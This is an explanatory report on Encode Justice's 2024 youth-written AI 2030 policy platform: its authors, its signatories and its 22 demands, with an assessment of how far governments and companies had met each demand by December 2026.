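# AI 2030: Encode Justice's youth call to action on AI

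## How AI 2030 was written, launched and signed

AI 2030 is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy platform that the youth group Encode Justice published on 16 May 2024, days before governments met in Seoul for an international AI summit. Five members of the group, aged 19 to 22, wrote it. They made 22 demands of governments and companies, all to be met by 2030, on issues from political advertising to autonomous weapons. Several hundred people and student organisations signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. AI 2030 gives no test for deciding when a government or company has met a demand.

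### From a ballot measure to a general agenda

Encode Justice, which later shortened its name to Encode, began in July 2020 as a campaign against a California ballot measure. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose. Two years earlier, the state legislature had passed a law to abolish cash bail, the money that an arrested person puts up to go free until trial. According to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, the law would have freed most people arrested for misdemeanours, held those accused of violent crimes, and let people arrested for less serious felonies make their case to a judge. Judges would have consulted risk assessments, which predict whether a person will miss the trial or face a new arrest. Parts of California already used these assessments, and the law would have made them compulsory. EPIC's *California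 Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), a notice from a privacy organisation, points to research showing that the tools carry biases of race, age, ethnicity and income.

The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, which kept the law from taking effect. Voters rejected the law in November 2020 by 56.4% to 43.6%, a gap of about 2.1 million votes, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). Encode Justice takes credit for helping to defeat the measure. It is hard to tell how much the students contributed, since the bail industry wanted the same result for its own reasons.

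Encode Justice stayed together after the vote and began working on surveillance, disinformation and, later, catastrophic risk. By its own account, it helped pass local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle, and its workshops on AI reached more than 20,000 students. It had 600 members in 30 countries in spring 2023, nearly 900 members that October and about 1,000 when AI 2030 came out.

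Encode Justice was late to take up generative AI. Revanur told Politico's technology newsletter, in DFD's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, that the group had been "somewhat skeptical" about its risks. A February 2023 New York Times article about a seductive and manipulative chatbot changed her mind. The shift became public with an open letter, which the advocacy-group directory InfluenceWatch dates to May 2023 in its entry *Encode Justice*. In the letter, Revanur and ten youth organisations asked congressional leaders and the White House science office to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards and to improve technical literacy in government. Revanur said the staff she met in congressional offices almost always handled judiciary or commerce matters and knew little about the technology. Soon afterwards, TIME reported, Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a roundtable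 on AI.

A second letter followed on 25 October 2023, this time with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. The letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), asked eight members of Congress for a federal licensing regime. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was safe, fair and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Outside evaluators would check for bias and behavioural manipulation, as well as loss of human control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The letter also called for a new oversight body, modelled on the US road-safety regulator, and binding international agreements.

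Much of AI 2030 is already in this letter. The letter rejected the "false choice" between the documented harms of today and the possible catastrophes of tomorrow, and AI 2030 repeats the argument, in places almost word for word. Both documents cite the same two warning signs: users had tricked GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and researchers had found that AI meant for drug discovery could propose tens of thousands of chemical weapons. AI 2030 leaves out one major part of the letter, its call for licences.

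### Five authors and 22 demands

Revanur, who was 19, wrote AI 2030 with Sunny Gandhi, Luke Drago, Adam Billen and Lysander Mawby, who were all 22. Revanur was Encode Justice's president. Gandhi ran its political affairs and had just finished a computer science degree at Indiana University. Billen directed policy while studying at American University, and Drago advised on AI and democracy from the United Kingdom.

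Gandhi wrote in a Fortune commentary four days after the launch that the work had taken months of research and discussion, with "constant consultation" of civil society leaders, computer scientists and policymakers. He did not name the people consulted or say what they had changed. Some people the authors spoke to had called it naive to demand so much and advised them to settle for smaller steps. Gandhi replied that small steps make no sense when the technology advances exponentially, and that rules for narrow uses of AI do not cover frontier models, the most capable of their time.

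It is unclear how far the five spoke for their generation. They write in the platform that Encode Justice "represents millions of young people across the globe", but the group has about a thousand members. In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (Quach, 2024), the reporter Katyanna Quach asked how the group finds out what young people want. Revanur pointed to its classroom workshops, where the organisers ask students how they use AI and how they feel about it. The workshops give the organisers some sense of students' views, but the students have not chosen anyone to represent them. Revanur also conceded that in some countries internet access is the more basic problem.

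*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) groups its demands under five headings, each with a short essay on the harms it addresses. The essay on trust covers deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass as real, and lonely people who turn to chatbots for company. The section on rights covers AI in decisions on jobs, schooling and criminal justice. It calls on governments to require impact assessments and independent audits. An impact assessment is a written study, made before or during an AI system's use, of how the system affects people's rights. In an independent audit, an outside party checks the system or its developer. The economic demands range from retraining to a possible basic income. The main demand on weapons is a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The last heading, cooperation,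 covers global institutions and national rules for foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

Each demand opens with the party that is supposed to act, so a count by addressee is simple.

| Heading | Governments | Companies | Public and private actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–9) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Rights (10–13) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
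| Work (14–16) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weapons (17–18) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperation (19–22) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |

AI 2030 relies mostly on governments. The five demands it addresses to companies alone all concern trust: deepfakes, labels on AI output, notices that a user is talking to a machine, a way to opt out, and control over personal data. It makes no demands of companies alone on jobs, weapons or the testing of advanced models. This fits Encode Justice's skepticism about voluntary promises. Gandhi called faith in corporate altruism "a reckless gamble", and Revanur told Quach that Meta and OpenAI had been willing to talk but that many companies engage only superficially. The trust demands fit less well, because saying what companies "should" do is also an appeal to goodwill unless a legislature turns it into law.

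AI 2030 uses "should" in twenty demands and "must" in only two. One of those two covers free speech and anonymity, and the other covers redress for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Only the final demand names particular governments, and it is aimed especially at the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Revanur described AI 2030 to Quach as a list for leaders and also as "a to-do list for us". She expected a global authority on AI to take years and meet plenty of resistance. Billen thought that watermarks on AI output and disclosure rules for political advertising were closer to happening.

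AI 2030 was released five days before the Seoul summit opened, timed in the hope of getting young people's concerns onto its agenda. The Washington Post covered the platform on the day of publication, and the South China Morning Post did so as the summit opened. AI 2030 was also intended for an American audience. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had been the first addressee of the October letter, and in the week of the launch he and a bipartisan group of senators presented a road map for AI legislation. In Fortune, Gandhi accused him of kicking the can down the road.

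### What the signatures add up to

People only had to fill out a short online form to sign. *AI 2030 – AI Policy Roadmap*, a forum post from about a day after the launch, puts the number of signers at over 300. According to the post, experts widely agreed that AI was risky, but few had endorsed the same list of policies, and the platform was meant to change that.

The list of signatories later grew. Encode Justice's *Our Signatories*, an undated later version, gives the number as 588 in its heading but prints only 373 names. Encode Justice's *Signature* lists 150 of these as "Today's Leaders", and a companion page lists the other 223 as "Tomorrow's Leaders". Most of the missing 215 are probably the members of the public whom the home page shows under a third label, "Public Support". The 373 names also exclude the ten people featured most prominently on the home page, who are the five authors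 and five famous supporters, including Bengio and Robinson.

The 373 entries on the printed list come to roughly 320 people once organisations and repeats are excluded. Forty-nine entries are organisations, mostly student clubs, and 14 of those have "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in their names. Others are less closely connected with the subject, such as a pre-law society at McGill University and a women's business club at Williams College, where Revanur studied. Several groups are represented more than once because their leaders also signed. The LOG OFF Movement, which campaigns on social media and young people, is listed with its executive director and another director. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appears twice, once with a middle initial and once without, and a student also appears twice. At least a dozen signers give a role at Encode Justice, from chapter directors in California,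 Florida and Indiana to a vice president. A few entries consist of only a first name or initials.

Gandhi cited a much larger figure, writing of backing from "over 15,000 young people in student organizations". Revanur (2024), in *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy*, wrote more precisely that university clubs and youth groups "representing more than 15,000 of our peers" had joined. So the figure is an estimate of the endorsing groups' combined membership, not a count of signatures, and some members may not have known about the platform.

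Design It For Us, a youth coalition on online safety, signed AI 2030 and then drew up its own AI platform. Its co-chair, Zamaan Qureshi, described the platform as "complementary" in The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* (2024).

Most of the politicians among the adult signatories had already left office, including Robinson, former New York mayor Bill de Blasio and former US congressman David Price. Audrey Tang's term as Taiwan's digital minister ended four days after the launch. No head of a leading AI company signed. Almost none of the signatories therefore had the power to carry out the demands, and the list is better evidence of what experts and campaigners could agree on than of what governments or companies were ready to do.

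It is unusual in this respect. Researchers and campaigners on AI had by then split into two loose camps. One studies harm that AI already does through discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. The other worries about future systems that could help to kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. The camps disagree partly about which harms deserve attention. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called talk of future harms a rhetorical sleight of hand that industry figures use to postpone accountability. She also distrusted licensing, which she thought could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that left companies without real liability when their systems went wrong.

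Kate Crawford, a co-founder of West's institute, signed AI 2030. So did Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, and Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Signatories from the other camp included Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn of catastrophe, along with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and become a whistleblower. The two camps had some common ground on weapons from the start. TIME noted that Bengio and Russell had signed a 2016 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and AI 2030 uses that letter's phrase "meaningful human control".

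Encode Justice chose this mixture deliberately. It had come to AI through a bail algorithm and later added catastrophic risk, without wanting to drop the older work. Its website argued that factionalism "serves no one", and Revanur presented the coalition's breadth as a selling point in a field she called "rife with factionalism". There is also a practical case for the mixture, since audits, monitoring and liability are useful against both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous model, and a legislator who hears two groups of experts contradict each other has an excuse to wait. AI 2030 does not call for licensing, which may have made it easier for West's allies to sign, and its last demand includes liability for negligent developers, which she had feared licensing would leave out. It is not known whether Encode Justice deliberately traded licensing for liability.

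Agreeing to the list of 22 items was also easy in one respect, because signers endorsed it as a whole and AI 2030 does not rank its demands. Their signatures don't show which demands they cared about. Crawford and Hendrycks could both sign and still disagree about what a government with limited time should do first, which the two camps had been arguing about all along.

Two signers gave their reasons for signing to the South China Morning Post in *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, though neither singled out a particular demand. Tang liked the group's "comprehensive approach to ethical AI development", with its attention to inclusion and safety, and hoped the call would help turn a "race to power" into a "race to safety". Zhu Xiaohu, one of two signers from mainland China, founded the Centre for Safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches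 people across most tasks). He had seen the goals when friends shared them on social media. He wanted young people to be heard and hoped for a safety-first approach over the next few years.

### The claim to be first

Encode Justice thanked new signers and suggested a social media post that called AI 2030 "the world's first youth-authored AI platform". The claim is doubtful, because a group of young people had launched a World Youth AI Manifesto two years earlier.

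That manifesto came from the AI Future Lab, a network that began in 2021 with 122 young leaders from more than 30 cities. AI Future Lab (2022) announced a conference for 11 and 12 February 2022, where participants from each world region would draft the text in workshops on the second day. The network launched the manifesto later that year in Kigali, at a youth event of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. In *Generation Connect unveils the voices and visions of youth*, Kalejs reports that the contributors named transparency, privacy and fairness as their most important values and called for training, investment and regulation. Young Africans added that digital infrastructure had to come before any discussion of AI. According to the text, 90% of the young people expected AI to affect their careers, and half felt comfortable sharing their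 data.

The manifesto was also a worldwide youth document, and it came before AI 2030. AI 2030 assigned each demand to a government or a company, while the manifesto was largely a statement of values and survey findings. After the launch, the AI Future Lab was still inviting young people to fill in a survey and help compile the manifesto. Its contributors were "youth and next gen leaders", a vaguer category than Encode Justice's under-25s.

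Young people in Europe had already made demands of public authorities about AI. Participants in an online seminar wrote the Council of Europe's *Declaration on Youth Participation in AI Governance* (2020), which asked European authorities for AI education, audits of how policies affect different groups, and places for young people on advisory boards. The closest match in form is *Debugging Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by FEMYSO, a European network of young Muslims. It appeared five months before AI 2030 and made recommendations to European lawmakers in six fields, including fairness audits for hiring systems, a tax on AI that replaces workers, and a ban on autonomous target selection. These precedents narrow Encode Justice's claim, but AI 2030 may well be the first youth-written list of AI demands to combine a worldwide scope with named addressees and a deadline.

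The 22 demands in AI 2030 do not include seats for young people on the bodies that oversee AI, so governments could meet them all without appointing any young people. The young Europeans of 2020 had wanted such seats, and Revanur's coalition had made them the main request of its May 2023 letter. AI 2030 also omits the October letter's request that lawmakers give civil society and the public a larger part in AI policy. Even so, Gandhi wrote that the authors aimed to bring youth voices into the governance of AI, and in June 2024 Revanur was still arguing that young people "must be brought to the table".

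## The demands on trust, rights and work

Revanur told Quach that she wanted leaders to "enact" the agenda by 2030, so laws and public budgets are a fairer test of progress than speeches or pledges. AI 2030 does not specify how many governments have to act, or whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year.

Each demand can be judged by whether a binding rule or funded programme exists, whom it covers and whether it is in force. The five governments named in the last demand (the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom) are a reasonable yardstick for coverage. A demand is met if rules or programmes that match its full text are in force in most of the five. It is partly met if a rule or programme covers only some of the people or some of the text, or has yet to start. It is not met if none exists. Where a demand addresses companies, a law that compels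 them counts for more than a voluntary practice. Laws older than AI 2030 also count, although they can't be credited to the platform.

By this standard, governments and companies had partly met 14 of the first 16 demands by December 2026 and fully met none. The two they had not met at all both concern work.

| No. | What AI 2030 asks | Of whom | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure of AI-made political advertising | Governments | Partly met | US state laws, no federal one |
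| 2 | Limits on deepfakes, with liability for weak safeguards | Companies | Partly met | Strong rules only on sexual images |
| 3 | Free speech and anonymity | Governments | Partly met | Labelling duties fall on companies, but identity checks are spreading |
| 4 | Labels on AI output that name the model | Companies | Partly met | Labels common, model names rare |
| 5 | Continuous notice that a user is talking to a machine | Companies | Partly met | EU and some US states |
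| 6 | A way to opt out of embedded AI | Companies | Partly met | Covers some feeds and decisions, not chatbots |
| 7 | Control and ownership of personal data | Companies | Partly met | Privacy laws give control, not ownership |
| 8 | Public education about AI | Governments | Partly met | Programmes in some school systems |
| 9 | Large-scale research to defend trust and truth | Public and private actors | Partly met | Work on watermarks and detection, but no large joint effort |
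| 10 | Public impact assessments and independent audits | Governments | Partly met | Few assessments are public, few audits independent |
| 11 | Monitoring of AI in use, and action on harm | Public and private actors | Partly met | EU duties for high-risk systems |
| 12 | Redress for violated rights | Governments | Partly met | Mostly through older laws |
| 13 | Research on detecting and reducing bias | Governments | Partly met | Scattered grants |
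| 14 | Research money moved to AI that assists people | Governments | Not met | No government has made the shift |
| 15 | A global retraining fund | Governments | Not met | No such fund |
| 16 | Openness to basic income and similar ideas | Governments | Partly met | Small schemes |

### Labels, notices and anonymity

Demand 4, on labels, has come closest to being met. Since September 2025, China has required AI-made content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file. India has required platforms to label synthetic audio and video since February 2026. The EU AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form and requires people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving developers until February 2027 to add the marks to systems already on the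 market.

AI 2030 asks for AI-generated content to carry a well-known warning symbol and the name of the model that made it. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring the model's name. It requires large providers to embed their own name and the system's version number in images, video and audio, but it does not cover text, and users can choose whether to add a visible label.

Billen was thinking of President Biden's executive order on AI when he told Quach that watermarks were achievable. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and most of the binding rules have come from other governments and US states.

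Demand 5, that users be told when they are talking to a machine, has followed a similar course. Billen's example was a customer-service call in which the caller cannot tell whether a person is on the line. The EU AI Act requires developers to build in a notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026, and its draft rules are due to start in January 2027.

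None of these laws gives adults the "clear and continuous" indicators that AI 2030 asks for. The EU notice has to appear only by the first interaction. A notice may also do little for the lonely chatbot users AI 2030 raises concerns about. Someone who downloads a companion app generally knows it is a machine and may grow attached to it anyway.

Demand 3 explains why AI 2030 wants companies to label AI-generated content. If people can no longer tell machine-made content from human content, websites can either have AI makers mark what their systems produce or have people prove that they are human. Requiring that proof would end anonymous speech for dissidents, whistleblowers and anyone else with a reason to hide their name. Revanur and colleagues call anonymity "a core right" and conclude that people should not have to verify their identity.

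The argument is sound but incomplete, because labels work only when the maker of the AI cooperates. A person who runs an open model on a private computer can leave the label off, and hidden marks often disappear when someone copies or edits a file. Labelling duties don't guarantee anonymity either. China has them and also requires internet users to register under their real names. Other governments have introduced identity checks to protect children. Britain has required age checks for pornography since July 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Under both measures, adults may have to show a document or scan their face.

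### Political advertising and deepfakes

Political advertising was the other area where Billen saw movement in 2024, because of an election bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar, but Congress did not pass the bill. More than 20 US states have laws on AI in election material, and California has required political committees to label AI-made advertisements since January 2025. Some of these laws have conflicted with free speech protections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two other California laws, which went beyond labels and restricted deceptive election deepfakes.

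AI 2030 bases its case for urgency on Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes. Revanur and colleagues write that nobody could debunk it in time, "and that party lost". The party did lose after the recording spread, but this does not show that the recording changed the result. Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18% of the vote, roughly five points behind the winner. In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that commentators had exaggerated the recording's influence and paid too little attention to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to the politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

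The Slovak recording is also a poor example for demand 1. A disclosure rule for political advertising binds campaigns that buy advertisements under their own name, and whoever made the recording had no intention of disclosing anything. The relevant demand is demand 2, which would make companies limit the spread of deepfakes.

Lawmakers have done more about sexual images than about any other part of that demand. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and make reasonable efforts to remove copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal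 rule.

The act covers people who publish images and platforms that host them. The last part of demand 2 would also hold developers responsible when their image generators' safeguards are easy to get around, which the act does not do. Minnesota has gone further than the act with a ban on "nudification" technology, which covers tools that add a realistic "intimate part" to an image that did not show one. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

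Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech too broadly. The court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question is unsettled.

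That question matters for AI 2030 because demand 3 is for narrowly written rules. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to nudification apps, argues that the Minnesota law was not narrowly tailored. Free-speech groups have a related complaint about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They expect its 48-hour deadline to lead platforms to delete lawful material too, because checking each request costs more than granting it. A government can therefore meet demand 2 while violating demand 3, and AI 2030 does not say which should take priority.

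### Opting out of embedded AI

Demand 6 would let users refuse an AI system built into a product, such as a chatbot or an algorithm that chooses what they see. Billen told Quach that Snapchat's chatbot was "glued to your home screen" with no easy way to remove it, and that Instagram's search sometimes opened a conversation with Meta's AI when he wanted ordinary results. He also said he had paid a lot of money for an app that limits his time on social media. Revanur thought companies could make small design changes without much effect on their profits.

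EU law already partly addressed feeds when AI 2030 came out. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a recommendation option that is not based on profiling the user, but it gives users no general right to switch off a chatbot like Snapchat's.

From January 2027, California's new rules on automated decisions will offer another kind of opt-out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must let people refuse an automated decision on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care, or else let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgment. They exempt many smaller businesses, as well as some tools that only assess an applicant's ability to perform, if these do not discriminate unlawfully. The right would not let Billen remove the chatbot from his screen, though it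 may matter more to a person's life than his examples do.

### Impact assessments and audits

Demand 10 asks governments for public impact assessments accompanied by independent audits. The audits should cover how developers build a system and how others use it. The assessments should measure fairness in treatment and outcomes across traits such as race, gender and socioeconomic status. They should also encourage developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives, including ones without AI.

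Colorado enacted a law close to part of this the day after Encode Justice published AI 2030. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, with reservations, on 17 May 2024. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about areas such as jobs, schooling, housing, credit and health care. Businesses that used such a system, or their contractors, had to assess its impact at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial change. Each assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe what the business had done about it.

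The act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to stop it. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to the legal foundation WLF. A federal court then issued a temporary restraining order, on 27 April according to Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

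Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the state's AI Act on 1 May and finished it in 12 days. The Senate passed the final version 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

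The EU AI Act instead lists high-risk uses of AI, among them hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. Before using many of these systems, public bodies and some private organizations, including lenders and life and health insurers, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Developers must check that their own systems comply with the Act.

| Part of demand 10 | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | EU AI Act |
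|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes, at least yearly | No | Yes, for public bodies and some private deployers |
| Publication | No, the deployer keeps it on file | No | A summary, mostly for public bodies |
| Independent audit | No | No | Only for some biometric systems |
| Fairness in treatment and outcomes | Yes, but not by socioeconomic status | Only through existing discrimination law | Risks to affected groups, with no set measure |
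| Search for less discriminatory alternatives | No | No | No |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 | August 2026, with a proposed delay |

The 2024 Colorado act defined discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact", which matches AI 2030's "treatment and outcomes" almost exactly. The act did less for openness. Developers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risk of discrimination, but deployers could keep their assessments private. The attorney general could demand a developer's documents, but the act exempted them from public records requests. An outside contractor could carry out an assessment, but the deployer would choose and pay the contractor.

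Colorado therefore now meets none of demand 10, down from about half on paper. The EU does better, though it also relies mainly on self-assessment. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for hiring, schooling and credit until as late as December 2027. The EU's rating is "partly met" regardless of the date, because the law would fall short of the demand even in full operation.

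An older New York City law best matches the audit half of the demand. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias by sex and race within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found only 18 such audits. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. Legislators can therefore write a public audit requirement, but they also have to stop companies from exempting themselves.

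### Redress

Under Demand 12, redress can come through either a lawsuit or a complaint to a public agency. A new Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people some of what they would need for either. A deployer has to tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. People can then ask to correct wrong personal data, though not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

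People cannot sue under the law if a company ignores these duties. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem that can be fixed, but companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this grace period. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

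EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decision-making technology. In October 2026 EPIC and two other consumer groups asked the state for stronger rules, while businesses wanted weaker ones. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Enforcement may not go much further anyway, because the budget is so small.

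Older law does more for people who have suffered discrimination. The new Colorado law preserves their right to sue under the state's discrimination statutes, and courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. It also voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a collective claim that Workday's hiring software had screened them out because of their age.

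California's chatbot law creates a new right to sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. The EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator, but it does not provide compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but abandoned it in 2025. These routes are enough for a verdict of "partly met". To use most of them, a person must first know that an AI system was involved, so Colorado's notices have some value even without a right to sue.

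### Work

The essay on work in AI 2030 relies on a "landmark" study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Revanur and colleagues, the study found that automation had been the main driver of US income inequality since 1980 and explained more than half of the growth in the wage gap between more and less educated workers. The description fits *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, published in Econometrica in 2022. Acemoglu also signed AI 2030, which does not mention that he co-wrote its main economic evidence. This is no reason to doubt the study, which came out two years before AI 2030, but the study and his signature are not independent endorsements.

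Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work machines and software had taken over between 1980 and 2016. Wages fell behind for groups that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. This pattern accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in wages between groups.

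AI 2030 gives the correct share but applies it to income inequality, which includes profits, rents and other returns on wealth as well as the wages the study covers. The study also ends in 2016, before generative AI, and deals largely with industrial robots, specialised machinery and older software. Those technologies hurt less educated workers most, but AI that writes and programs may affect other groups. The study is good evidence that automation can widen wage gaps over decades, but it is little help in predicting which workers AI will displace.

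Demand 15, the global retraining fund, is the clearest failure among the 16. No government appears to have proposed one. The nearest proposal is a global fund for AI, which a United Nations expert advisory body recommended in September 2024. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for such a fund. It would help poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power, so it shares AI 2030's focus on the Global South. But it is meant to help countries use AI, whereas demand 15 is mainly about workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The EU has a fund that retrains workers after mass layoffs, but it serves only its own member states.

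A global fund is hard to set up because the countries that would pay for it are not the ones that would benefit most. AI 2030 does not say who should contribute or how much. It could have suggested a tax on automation, as FEMYSO had done.

Demand 14 would move public research money towards AI that makes people more capable, such as tutoring systems and tools for precision medicine. This is close to Acemoglu's view that governments should steer technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Governments do fund tutoring and medical AI, but they have not taken the money from their spending on more capable general systems.

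Demand 16 is the easiest of the 16 to satisfy. It asks governments to "be willing to consider" ideas such as a universal basic income or cooperative ownership, and only if economic conditions call for it. Ireland began paying a weekly basic income to 2,000 artists in 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI. A government could meet the wording by holding a debate, but that would not help the student in AI 2030 who "cannot be sure that their dream job will still exist".

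## The demands on weapons, safety and international cooperation

By the same standard, governments and companies had partly met four of the last six demands by December 2026. They had not met the demands for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a global authority on AI.

| No. | What AI 2030 asks | Of whom | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons | Governments | Not met | Drafting runs to 2028 and may produce optional rules |
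| 18 | Investment in AI for peacekeeping | Public and private actors | Partly met | Small UN programmes |
| 19 | A global authority on AI | Governments | Not met | UN bodies can only study and discuss |
| 20 | A global safety institute like CERN | Governments | Partly met | National institutes cooperate, but share no laboratory |
| 21 | Shared benefits and less environmental harm | Governments | Partly met | Some development money, little on the environment |
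| 22 | National rules for foundation models | Governments | Partly met | EU and US state laws, weak on liability |

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Demand 17 asks governments to ratify a treaty against "fully autonomous, offensive weapon systems that lack meaningful human control". On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on an "instrument" covering such weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and landmines. A group of government experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The rules they propose could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

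The experts' two years end in November 2028. Governments will then have about 13 months to agree on, sign and ratify a treaty if "by 2030" means the start of that year, or about 25 months if it means the end. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines was unusually fast, and it took about 15 months just to get from its first signatures to taking effect. The later deadline is therefore possible only if the experts propose binding rules and governments accept them almost at once.

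That looks unlikely after the week in Geneva. The convention works by consensus, so Russia could block formal negotiations and keep out observers, including the European Union. Delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports that EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil and other supporters of firm rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

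Revanur and colleagues had suggested this convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention as models for the treaty. Neither is a good model, because the first has a consensus rule that gives every member a veto, and the second has no inspectors to check compliance. The landmine treaty is a better precedent, because willing governments left the consensus talks and negotiated it among themselves. Enough countries oppose autonomous weapons to do the same. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject and only three voted against. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, and a weapons ban without them would not cover many of the armies most able to build such weapons.

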